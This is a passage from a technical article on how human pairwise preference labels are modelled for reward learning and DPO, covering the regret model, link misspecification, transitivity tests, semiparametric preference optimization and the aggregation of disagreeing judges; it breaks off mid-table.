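Taken together, the 1,812 answers are about 10³⁷ times as probable under the regret model as under the partial return model, although the average gap per answer is small and none of the models predicts individual answers well. The researchers chose many of the pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on random clips.

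The logistic-linear model fits a separate weight to each part of regret. It scores a clip by the weighted sum of the value of its starting state, its partial return and the value of its final state. The fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. If people followed partial return, the weights on the two state values would be zero, and if they followed regret, all three weights would have the same size. The subjects weighted the final state's value almost as heavily as partial return, but the starting state's value only about half as heavily.

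This means they gave some credit for a lucky starting position. Suppose two vans drive straight toward the destination for two moves, one from ten moves away and the other from four. Both clips have a partial return of −2 and no regret, so both simple models predict an even split. The fitted weights predict that 70 percent of people would choose the closer van.

### What each model learned

The regret model, which described people's choices better, also led to somewhat better policies. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward function to the subjects' answers under each model, then found the best policy for that function and scored it on the true reward. Both models always produced near-optimal policies with 181 or more answers, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 91.

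The partial return model did this well only after the dataset was expanded to include pairs in which one clip ended the episode earlier than the other. Without those pairs, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7, while the policy learned with regret scored 0.999. This happened because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the level of the reward, as explained earlier. The failure would occur even if people followed partial return perfectly, so the table of losses is better evidence about how they choose.

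Regret is harder to compute because V depends on the best policy for a reward function that is still changing during training. Knox and colleagues prepared policies for 70 other reward functions and recorded how much of each feature every policy would collect from each state. They could then approximate V for any new weights as the highest weighted total among these policies. This works on a small grid with six known features, but choosing suitable policies would be harder in a complex task.

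The regret model also assumes that judges know the best continuation. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the value that the judge believes will follow. A subject in the delivery task who didn't know about a shortcut, for example, might prefer a clip that heads the long way round. The regret model could fit this preference only by changing the rewards, whereas the bootstrapped return can allow for the mistaken belief. *SP3O* (2026) uses another intermediate model, which assumes that judges know where the policy they are watching would go next, but not what the best policy would do.

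### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their choices would fit the model better. They used the same delivery task and three kinds of intervention. The first displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. The second taught subjects to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback. The third changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

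The table shows how often the subjects' answers matched a rule that always picks the clip with the higher partial return or the lower regret.

| Intervention | Target | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teaching the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
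| Teaching, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teaching, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

When no one tried to influence them, people's choices were closer to regret than to partial return in every experiment. Showing or teaching people one of these quantities moved their choices toward it. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, which was significant only for partial return. In the new task, which replaced the van with a spaceship and used different rewards, subjects who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return. The researchers suspect fatigue was the reason.

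A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Neither of the new questions significantly shifted answers in the intended direction. One, meant to draw attention to the expected outcome, significantly shifted them toward regret instead, so the effect of a change in wording is hard to predict.

Steered answers usually produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's answers. The main exception was teaching partial return in the original task, where the dataset again had few pairs with clips that ended early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results.

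Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the quantity. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence because they treated answers as independent observations, even though each person gave about 50. In the teaching experiment, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The shift toward partial return is still convincing because it is large and appeared with all three interventions.

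### Does steering change what is measured?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that no simple model will ever describe people's choices perfectly, so training people and wording questions carefully can correct the mismatch that remains even with better models. Steering people in this way also lets developers choose a preference model that is easier to learn from. Developers could also collect two datasets by asking different questions. Answers based on partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers based on regret would show whether buying the ticket was wise.

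A steered label may reflect the instruction more than the person's own judgment. Subjects rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The disagreement did little harm in this experiment because both rules used the reward function that the researchers had taught everyone.

Outside the laboratory, the developer doesn't know the reward function and is trying to learn it. Suppose a household robot leaves a knife at the edge of a table. A judge who considers the quality of the decision would object even if the knife didn't fall, but one who considers only immediate outcomes would have no reason to. If judges consider only immediate outcomes and no clip shows a knife falling, the learned reward won't include the danger.

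Even a question that isn't designed to steer annotators influences their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgments because they believed their answers would train an AI system. They suggest treating preference labels as survey answers, which always depend partly on how the questions are worded.

Successful training could also remove useful noise. People who always picked the higher partial return would reveal only the order of the rewards, which isn't enough to choose between gambles. Regret avoids this problem because regret labels already reflect the odds. Knox and colleagues tested both kinds of label in simulated grids where some squares gave a random win or loss. In two of four reward settings, noiseless partial return labels led to a near-optimal policy in none of ten grids, while noiseless regret labels did so in all ten.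 Developers who want very consistent judges therefore have a reason to train them to judge by regret, even though it is more tiring to calculate.

### Logistic or probit?

The delivery experiment doesn't test the logistic curve, because all the fitted models used it. The obvious alternative, the probit link, usually gives a very similar fit. In 1967, Chambers and Cox designed tests to tell the two apart. Giles (2016), in *choosing between logit and probit models*, reviews such tests and concludes that they are only modestly effective and need relatively large samples.

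We can estimate how many comparisons it takes to tell the two curves apart by assuming that one is correct and rescaling the other to fit it as closely as possible. We then pick whichever curve makes the labels more probable. The table shows how many comparisons we need to pick the correct curve 95 percent of the time, if we already know the relative positions of the items.

| Range of score gaps | Comparisons needed |
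|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | about 700,000 |
| 0 to 5 | about 6,500 |

The smaller range is realistic for recent annotation data. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating AI systems, collected 2,696 votes from seven people on six systems. The fitted scores of the best and worst systems differed by 1.49, which implies that the best beats the worst 82 percent of the time. The first row assumes six equally spaced systems with this range, so the benchmark would need over 250 times as many votes to identify the curve.

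Larger gaps make the curves easier to tell apart because they differ in their tails, but careless answers can obscure that difference. At a gap of 5, the logistic link predicts that people choose the worse option 0.7 percent of the time, and the rescaled probit predicts 0.3 percent. If people who follow the probit also click at random on 1 percent of questions, their error rate rises to 0.8 percent. An analyst who ignored the random clicks could easily mistake them for evidence of a logistic curve.

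The choice of score matters far more than the choice between these two curves. In the delivery experiment, replacing partial return with regret lowered the average loss by 0.047. Even with gaps of up to 5, replacing the wrong curve with the right one would lower it by only about 0.0008.

### Do preferences form a consistent order?

Tests of transitivity don't depend on the curve, but they also need a lot of data. In the earlier example, people prefer A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires them to prefer A over C at least 70 percent of the time. If the true figure is 65 percent, the shortfall reaches twice its standard error with about 700 labels comparing A with C and another 700 comparing B with C.

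If the true figure is 70 percent, strong transitivity holds but the logistic link's prediction of 78 percent is wrong. Detecting the error takes about 330 labels on each of the three pairs. This is much easier than distinguishing the logistic link from the probit, but few preference datasets have that many labels per pair.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed more powerful tests for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a match. Under a single-score model, the expected margins around any loop of items must add up to zero. Applying their tests to real data, they found substantial intransitivity that earlier analyses had missed. This is a reason not to assume that a single score fits, though it doesn't measure how often one person's yes-or-no choices are intransitive.

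Raw majorities can mislead about whether preferences form a cycle. If three options are equally good and people vote on each pair independently, the majorities form a cycle 25 percent of the time by chance. If there is a real cycle in which each option beats the next 55 percent of the time, the majorities from 100 votes on each pair show it only about half the time.

Most tests assume that preferences are transitive unless the data show otherwise, so a small dataset can pass because it contains too little evidence of violations. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) aims to confirm transitivity rather than only detect violations. A developer who plans to rely on a single score needs that confirmation.

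*TASTE* (2026) applies a similar check to a dataset in which designers judged AI-generated graphics. If five judges ranked four designs per prompt at random, their majority preferences would contain a cycle on 21.1 percent of prompts. A lower rate suggests that the judges share an order and differ by random noise, while a higher rate suggests groups with opposing tastes. The check can't detect whether an individual judge is inconsistent, because a single ranking never contains a cycle. Detecting that would require asking the same person about the same pairs many times.

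### What the noise consists of

The Bradley–Terry model treats every vote for the lower-scored option as a random error whose probability depends only on the score gap. If the votes in *WorldJen* depended only on the fitted scores of the six systems, with independent errors, two annotators voting on the same pair of videos would agree at most about 62 percent of the time. They agreed 66.9 percent of the time on average. Annotators were probably responding to differences between the individual videos, which one score per system leaves out. A better system sometimes produces the worse video, and a vote against it is then not an error.

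Reliability also varies between people. One pair of *WorldJen* annotators agreed 76 percent of the time. If the members of a pair are equally reliable and err independently, each annotator in this pair picks the better video 86 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent in a pair with average agreement. A logistic model with one noise scale cannot represent this difference.

The position of an answer can also affect choices. If people choosing between two equally good answers pick the one in a certain position 70 percent of the time, we can represent this by adding 0.85 to the score of whichever answer is in that position. Showing the answers in random order prevents either from benefiting on average, but the combined choices still make the gap between their scores look smaller than it is. A true gap of 2 looks like 1.75, and a gap of 0.5 looks like 0.42. Small gaps shrink by a larger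 percentage than large ones, so rescaling the scores can't fully correct the distortion. A developer who records the order can estimate the position effect as one extra parameter.

There is less evidence for a constant rate of random answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of 10 percent, but when Knox and colleagues estimated the rate from their own data, adding it didn't improve any model's loss to three decimal places. However, they had already removed everyone who ever preferred hitting a sheep, a mistake that random clicking would produce. So a term for random answers may be unnecessary for attentive, well-trained subjects but still necessary for ordinary annotators. A developer could estimate the annotators' error rate directly by including a few comparisons with an obvious answer.

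## What happens when the assumed link is wrong?

A developer who knows that some labels are random can add the rate of random labels to the model, as Christiano and colleagues did. If the developer doesn't know, they will probably fit the ordinary logistic model, and more labels won't correct the resulting errors.

Suppose answers A, B and C have true scores of 5, 1 and 0. Judges follow the logistic link on 90 percent of comparisons and flip a coin on the rest. They then prefer A to B 93.4 percent of the time, which implies a gap of 2.65 under the logistic link instead of the true gap of 4. Their preference for B over C implies a gap of 0.89 instead of 1. The gap between A and C should be the sum of these, 3.53, but the judges' preference for A over C implies only 2.82, so no logistic reward fits all three pairs exactly.

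The table shows the best compromise when judges compare the three pairs equally often and the number of labels is unlimited.

| Pair | True gap | True preference | Its log-odds | Fitted gap | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 | 2.40 | 91.7% |
| B over C | 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 69.1% |
| A over C | 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 | 3.20 | 96.1% |

The fitted reward preserves the direction of each preference, because coin flips pull a probability toward 50 percent but not past it. However, it distorts the relative sizes of the gaps. A's true lead over B is four times B's lead over C, but in the fitted reward it is only three times as large.

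A wrong link also affects a policy trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. At a penalty weight of β = 1, the true rewards would multiply the odds of A over B by 55 and those of B over C by 2.7. The fitted rewards multiply them by 11 and 2.2. Lowering β to 0.6 restores the factor of 55 for A over B but raises the factor for B over C to 3.8, so no β gives the policy that the true rewards would give.

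### When the order changes too

Even with the wrong link, the fitted order is correct if judges compare every pair equally often and each answer has its own free score. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by total wins, and a better answer is more likely than a worse one to beat any given opponent.

Uneven comparisons remove this protection. Suppose A has a true score of 5 and judges compare it only with D, which scores 0. B has a true score of 4, and judges compare it only with C, which scores 2. They also compare C with D. With the same 10 percent of coin flips, A's estimated lead over D shrinks from 5 to 2.82. B's estimated lead over D is the sum of B's lead over C and C's lead over D, each of which shrinks from 2 to 1.68, for a total of 3.36. The model therefore predicts that judges prefer B to A 63 percent of the time, but they actually prefer A 71 percent of the time.

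Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, so an answer gets a higher score when its comparisons cover the same total gap in several small steps instead of one large one. In this example, about one direct comparison of A with B for every 14 on each of the other pairs is enough to correct the order.

### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe exactly what the fit converges to. Let p be the true probability that judges prefer the first answer in a pair, and q the model's prediction. With unlimited labels,

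average logistic loss = constant + sum over pairs of (share of comparisons) × KL(p, q),

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

The constant is the loss of a model that predicts every true probability exactly. The second term is the KL divergence for a single binary outcome, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Training can change only the second term, so it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often judges compared it.

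Because of these weights, the same judges can produce different rewards depending on which pairs a developer sends them. The next table uses the three earlier answers, with scores of 5, 1 and 0.

| Pairs compared | Fitted gap, A over B | Fitted gap, B over C | Ratio (true ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 2.40 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| A with B, B with C | 2.65 | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| A with B, A with C | 2.65 | 0.18 | 14.9 |
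| A with C, B with C | 1.94 | 0.89 | 2.2 |

In the third row, the model fits both compared pairs perfectly but predicts that judges prefer B to C only 54 percent of the time, while the true rate is 71 percent. Testing the model on new labels for the same two pairs would not reveal this error.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory with a small neural network and simulated labels. They constructed two sets of preferences with the same nearest Bradley–Terry model, only one of which followed that model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted scores approached the same target for both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the other.

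The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if, for a given prompt, the winning answer comes from one distribution and the losing answer independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. For example, if one answer makes up 30 percent of winners and 10 percent of losers, its score is log 3. If another makes up 20 percent of winners and 40 percent of losers, its score is −log 2. The model predicts that the first beats the second six times in seven, which matches the rate implied by the two distributions.

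A developer can satisfy this condition by generating good and bad answers separately. Editing a bad answer into a good one violates it, because the good answer then depends on the bad one. Pukdee and colleagues treat such data as a warning sign that the model may be wrong, though the preferences could still happen to fit it.

### Why a larger network doesn't help

A reward model with more parameters can assign scores more flexibly, but it still has to model every preference as a difference between two scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from this form. For three answers A, B and C, they add the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and call the sum the curl. The curl is zero for every triple exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In their worked example, it is 2.65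 + 0.89 − 2.82 = 0.71.

The average squared curl provably limits how low the loss can go. A large enough network can bring the loss to within 1/24 of the average squared curl above its theoretical minimum. If the true and predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the remaining excess is also at least a fixed fraction of that average, so extra capacity can't remove it. This can happen even when preferences contain no cycle, and in the worked case they have a perfectly consistent order.

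The excess loss can be very hard to notice. In the worked case, the average loss is 0.357, compared with 0.355 for a model that knows the true probabilities. The curl is easier to test directly, but it still needs about 320 labels on each of the three pairs to reach twice its standard error. Wills and colleagues leave building a practical estimator for large datasets to future work.

### How much accuracy can a low loss guarantee?

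Developers often care mainly about whether the reward model picks the answer that most judges prefer. Wills and colleagues give a standard inequality for this. Let the excess loss be the average logistic loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Then

lost accuracy ≤ √( 2 × excess loss ),

where lost accuracy is the shortfall from always predicting the majority preference. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees that the model loses at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point requires an excess of 0.00005.

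The proof starts with one pair. The model loses accuracy on it only if p and q are on opposite sides of one half, and the loss is then at most 2|p − q|. Pinsker's inequality bounds |p − q| by √(KL(p, q)/2), so the loss is at most √(2 × KL(p, q)). Averaging over pairs preserves the inequality.

The bound is nearly exact in the worst case. If judges prefer A 60 percent of the time and the model puts A's chance just below 50 percent, the excess loss is 0.0201 and the bound is 20.1 points. The model's accuracy falls by 20 points, from 60 percent to 40. In the worked case, the excess loss is 0.002 and the bound is 6.4 points, but the model loses no accuracy because the fitted order is correct.

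To use the inequality, a developer needs to know the lowest possible loss, which depends on how often judges would disagree about each pair. Datasets with one label per pair don't show how often they would. The inequality also covers only pairs like those in the data. Finally, accuracy ignores the sizes of the reward gaps, which a wrong link distorts first.

For a model trained with DPO, accuracy measures only how often training has raised the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both answers may still have become less likely, as in the Reddit summarization experiment.

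Developers can compare their model's loss only with that of other models they could train. Mohri and Zhong prove in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that this comparison can guarantee nothing about accuracy. Suppose two answers are so similar that no network of a given kind can separate their scores by more than 0.001, and judges always prefer the second. The best such network has a loss of 0.6926 on this pair. A network that gives all answers the same score has a loss of 0.6931, only 0.0005 higher, but it never identifies the better answer, and Mohri and Zhong count its tie as an error.

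This is consistent with the inequality. An unrestricted predictor could reach a loss of zero on the pair, so the excess, as Wills and colleagues define it, is 0.69, and the inequality then allows any loss of accuracy. The example is also extreme, because every comparison is of the same pair. Confusing two near-synonyms usually does little harm if the model ranks clearly different answers correctly.

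Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring every network of the given kind to separate the scores of every pair of answers by a margin of at least γ. The lost accuracy is then at most the excess loss divided by γ, apart from terms that describe the limits of that kind of network. With γ = 0.5, an excess loss of 0.01 would reduce accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Ordinary networks can't meet this requirement because their scores change continuously. If a network scores A higher for one prompt and B higher for another, it can give them equal scores for some prompt in between.

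Their alternative puts the margin into the loss:

loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) − γ ).

Requiring a margin between the two scores makes training push harder on pairs that are correctly ordered but still close in score. It also adds an error term to the guarantee, and the size of that term depends on how well the network can achieve the margin. A fixed margin forces apart the scores of answers that mean nearly the same thing, so Mohri and Zhong make the margin proportional to the difference in meaning. On separable data, a network can satisfy any margin by scaling up its scores, and the same scaling makes DPO's penalty for leaving its reference model ineffective.

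### Learning the curve from the data

If the link function is in doubt, a developer can estimate it along with the scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) does this for sports results. The method starts with an ordinary logistic fit, sorts the pairs of players by their score gap, and fits the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates. It then adjusts the scores to suit the new curve and repeats both steps, and the fit to the training data never gets worse.

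The curve comes from isotonic regression, which averages neighboring win rates that are out of order. If the observed rates, in order of increasing gap, are 55, 70, 60 and 90 percent, the algorithm replaces both the 70 and the 60 with their average, 65 percent (assuming equal numbers of matches). It continues until no rate is lower than the one before it, then draws straight lines between the resulting levels.

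This flexibility has several drawbacks. The loss is no longer convex in the scores after the first step, so the method may stop at a suboptimal solution. The curve has flat stretches, so it can predict an exact tie between players with different scores. Yamasaki considers this reasonable when there is too little data to rank them, but recommends ranking players by the sum of their predicted win probabilities against everyone else instead of by score. The curve can also reach 0 or 1, so a single upset in new data can make the logistic loss infinite, as with the linear link, while squared error stays finite.

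Yamasaki reports that the method can improve predictions and rankings for Premier League football, Major League Baseball and professional tennis. However, it would not recover the reward in the worked case. The logistic fit there gives gaps of 2.40, 0.80 and 3.20, and the true probabilities already rise with these gaps. A new curve can therefore pass through all three points and make every prediction exact, which leaves no reason to change the scores. A's lead over B would still be three times B's lead over C.

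A model with an adjustable lapse rate would do better here, because the true curve has that form and fitting one extra parameter is enough to recover the gaps of 4, 1 and 5. The isotonic method allows too many curves to identify the right one from three pairs.

### Why additivity can fix the reward

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows when preferences do determine the relative sizes of reward gaps under an unknown link. The argument begins with DPO's formula for the implied reward. For a comparison of answers A and B to the same prompt, let

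t = log( π(A)/π_ref(A) ) − log( π(B)/π_ref(B) )

P(A preferred to B) = Ψ(t),

where Ψ is any increasing curve. Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both answers affect the probability only through the one number t. DPO fixes Ψ as a logistic function with a chosen β. Kallus leaves it free, so β becomes part of the unknown curve.

The data then can't determine the unit of the reward. Kallus avoids the need for a unit by having the developer set a limit on the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. After training, the developer scales the policy's shift from the reference up or down until the divergence equals this limit. Doubling every reward changes the scaling but not the final policy.

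The remaining worry is that an increasing transformation of the gaps might fit the labels just as well as the true ones. If each prompt had only two possible answers, many such transformations would. With three answers, the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A transformation m of the true gaps therefore has to satisfy

m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v).

For example, taking square roots turns gaps of 4, 1 and 5 into 2, 1 and 2.24, which preserves their order, but 2 and 1 don't sum to 2.24. Among increasing functions, only multiplication by a constant satisfies the equation for all u and v. This determines the rewards of the answers to each prompt up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt.

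The theorem requires gaps of every size in the relevant range, including arbitrarily small ones. It also requires that judges could be asked to compare every pair within the triples. The three pairs in the worked case fall far short of these requirements. If a dataset has one comparison per prompt, the learner must also combine evidence from different prompts, which works only if the policy's structure carries over between them.

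### Three ways to fit a policy

Kallus proposes three methods that train the policy directly. The first, PSPO, computes t for every comparison under each candidate policy, fits the best increasing curve by isotonic regression, and measures how probable the labels are under that curve. It then chooses the policy that gives the labels the highest probability. Kallus proves that the chosen policy converges to the ideal policy as the data grow, but doesn't show how fast. Small changes to the policy can reorder the comparisons and change the fitted curve abruptly, which makes the objective hard to optimize.

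OSPO replaces the increasing curve with a local average. For each comparison, it estimates the chance of a positive label from the labels of other comparisons with similar values of t. Kallus proves that errors in this estimate affect the policy only through products of two small errors, so if the curve is smooth enough and there are many labels, having to estimate it barely reduces accuracy. However, reversing the sign of every t leaves the local averages equally good at predicting the labels, so training may find a policy that favors the worse answers. The developer has to check whether t rises or falls with the labels and reverse the policy's shift if it falls.

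RSPO avoids estimating the link by taking one comparison in which the first answer won and another in which the first answer lost, and checking whether t is larger for the win. The share of such pairs in the right order is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Any increasing link gives the true gaps the highest possible AUC. Unlike a count of correctly predicted preferences, the AUC depends on which gaps are larger as well as on which answers are better.

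A computer can't maximize this share directly with gradients, so the practical version uses a smooth loss. Let s be the shift toward the winning answer in one comparison, and s′ the shift in another:

DPO: log( 1 + exp(−s) )

practical RSPO: log( 1 + exp(−(s + s′)) ).

This is easy to add to existing DPO code, but it uses the logistic function again, and the theorem for exact RSPO doesn't cover it. Even the exact method may need far more data than OSPO. For one class of flexible policies, Kallus's bound on the error with n labels shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many labels with OSPO and about 4,000 times as many with RSPO.

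### The methods in experiments

Kallus first tested the methods on a simulated task with 10 possible answers per prompt. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and there were 1,000 runs. The labels came from a link that shifts the reward gap up or down by s, with equal probability, before applying a steep logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = ½ σ(4(u − s)) + ½ σ(4(u + s)),

where u is the true gap. At s = 0 this is a logistic link. At s = 1.5 it is nearly flat around zero, and an answer with a lead of 1 wins 56 percent of the time instead of 98 percent.

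All the methods did well at s = 0. As s increased, DPO's policies earned less reward. OSPO did best at every value of s. PSPO earned less than OSPO but stayed roughly level. The practical version of RSPO held up under small shifts but deteriorated under larger ones, as DPO did.

The formula also describes a group of judges in which half favor the answer in one screen position and half favor the answer in the other. At s = 1.5, each judge would choose the answer in their favored position 99.8 percent of the time when the two answers are equally good. The simulation therefore shows that a severely wrong link can harm DPO, but it provides little evidence about the effect of milder errors, such as coin flips on a tenth of the labels.

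The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter language model. Kallus generated two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and drew labels from a gentler version of the same link. The results were similar. The methods performed about equally under the logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the link moved away from it. This time the practical version of RSPO was the most stable of the new methods. PSPO and OSPO were noisy, even though Kallus had added a small logistic term to their curves to help training.

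This experiment is weak evidence about ordinary language-model training. Kallus ran each method only four times, with 25 updates of 16 comparisons per run, and tested the policies on 64 prompts from the same set that supplied the training data. He recommends reading the results qualitatively. The labels also came from a single reward function and a single curve, exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show whether the new methods would help with human judges.

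The theory assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy. If it can't, each of the three methods leads to a different compromise, and Kallus gives no bound on how far these compromises are from the best available policy. The theory also assumes that the same curve applies to every comparison, which is false if judges are noisier about some kinds of prompt than others.

A weaker assumption allows the curve to differ from pair to pair, as long as the better answer always wins more than half the time. Econometricians have studied this case since the 1970s. The labels then show only which answer is better, so they generally can't determine the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. An exception is a score that is a weighted sum of features, where the signs of many different gaps can determine the weights up to scale. Even then, the error of the standard estimator shrinks only as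 n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of the usual four times.

### Using only the direction

A learner that can keep asking questions may not need the sizes of the gaps. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, improve a policy by repeatedly asking which of two versions is better. In each round, their algorithm

1. adds a small random change to the policy's parameters,
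2. generates N pairs of batches, with D attempts by the old policy in one batch and D by the new policy in the other,
3. asks a judge which batch in each pair is better, and
4. moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the new policy wins the majority of the votes, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

A small change to the policy improves it when the change has a positive component along the gradient of the expected reward. The majority vote therefore gives a direction that improves the policy on average. The algorithm never uses the link function's formula, but the function must still be increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero.

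Judges need to see batches of attempts because a better policy doesn't always win more comparisons of single attempts. Suppose one policy always scores 2, while another scores 10 in 40 percent of attempts and 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 4 rather than 2. If logistic judges compare single attempts, it wins only 47 percent of the time, so with enough judges, the majority would choose the wrong policy. If they compare the average quality of ten attempts by each policy, it wins 81 percent of the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average over large batches accurately.

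The method also needs new judgments in every round, so it can't learn from an existing dataset. It is guaranteed to converge only to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy. The bound on the remaining slope includes a term that scales as √(dH/T), where d is the number of parameters, H the number of steps per attempt and T the number of rounds. For a controller with 10,000 parameters and 100-step attempts, this term falls below 1 only after a million rounds, each requiring N new judgments. Another term shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many judgments per round. Because it needs so many judgments, the method is better suited to small policies with an automated judge than to language models with human annotators.

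## What does the fitted reward mean when people disagree?

Even if every judge follows the logistic link exactly, labels pooled from many judges usually don't, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Suppose half the judges give answers A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half have no preference. Across all judges, A beats B 69 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, so the log-odds are 0.80 in each case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's log-odds of beating C would be the sum, 1.60, but they are only 1.05. The fit still converges to the nearest Bradley–Terry model, but that model may not describe any of the judges.

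### A strong minority and a mild majority

Suppose 30 percent of people favor A by 10 points and 70 percent favor B by 1 point. A's win rate is then

0.3 × σ(10) + 0.7 × σ(−1) = 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49.

The fitted reward is 0.05 higher for B than for A, although people's average reward is 2.3 points higher for A (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3).

On one reading, the fit does not account for how much people care. For example, A might be a recipe with an allergy warning and B the same recipe without it. Most readers find the warning slightly annoying, but some badly need it. A developer who wants to do the most good would choose A.

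On the other reading, it is right that a few strong scores cannot outweigh a majority in the fit. If the developer used the average, anyone with a large enough score could decide the outcome alone. A gap of 10 also need not mean strong feelings, because labels identify a gap only relative to the judge's noise. A person who mildly prefers A but answers very consistently would have the same gap.

The fit partly reflects how strong people's preferences are. If everyone always chose their favorite, A would win only 30 percent of the time. It wins 49 percent because the majority's preference is weak enough that they often choose A. But the logistic curve caps each person's influence. Raising the minority's gap from 10 to 100 would increase A's win rate by about a thousandth of a percentage point. Estimating the average gap would therefore take a very large number of labels, even if the developer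 knew who belonged to the minority. Minority members choose B only once in 22,000 comparisons if their gap is 10 and once in 3,000 if it is 8.

### The Borda count

According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Bradley–Terry fit to more than two answers puts them in the same order as a Borda count. In a Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. The two orders match only under certain conditions, which require that each answer has its own free score and that judges compare all pairs equally often.

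The reason is that the logistic fit matches each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins. For each answer i,

sum over j of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = sum over j of pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of judges who prefer i to j. If each judge follows a fixed ranking, the right-hand side is the average number of answers that judges rank below i, which is i's Borda count divided by the number of judges. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, because σ is increasing. The scores and the Borda counts must therefore have the same order.

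This order can differ from the majority's. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. The fitted model agrees with the Borda count:

| Pair | Share preferring the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

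B comes first because nobody ranks it last. If the developer had left out C, which is nobody's favorite, the model would have ranked A above B. Including or leaving out one answer can therefore change the order of the others, even when the judges stay the same.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses that imitate two other voting rules. Copeland's rule ranks each answer by how many opponents it beats by a majority, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Both put A first in this example. The Kemeny loss for one label is 1 − σ(gap/τ), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. It has the same shape as KTO's loss, and when τ is small it approximately counts contradicted votes. The Copeland loss is a less convincing imitation of its rule. The paper proves that it follows the majority on a single pair, but as the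 loss becomes sharper, its total over many pairs also counts contradicted votes, which is Kemeny's criterion.

### When everyone's preference is reversed

If everyone ranks one answer above another, the preferred answer gets more Borda points. Social choice theorists call this property Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that this property can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features. Their theorem covers the logistic loss and most other convex losses in common use.

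The construction has three answers and a near-copy of each. The table uses the numbers in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), which correct a slip in the original proof. Sixty percent of people have weights (1, 1), and the other 40 percent have weights (−1, 0). Everyone always picks the answer with the higher score, and judges compare all pairs equally often.

| Answer | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
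|---|---|---|---|---|
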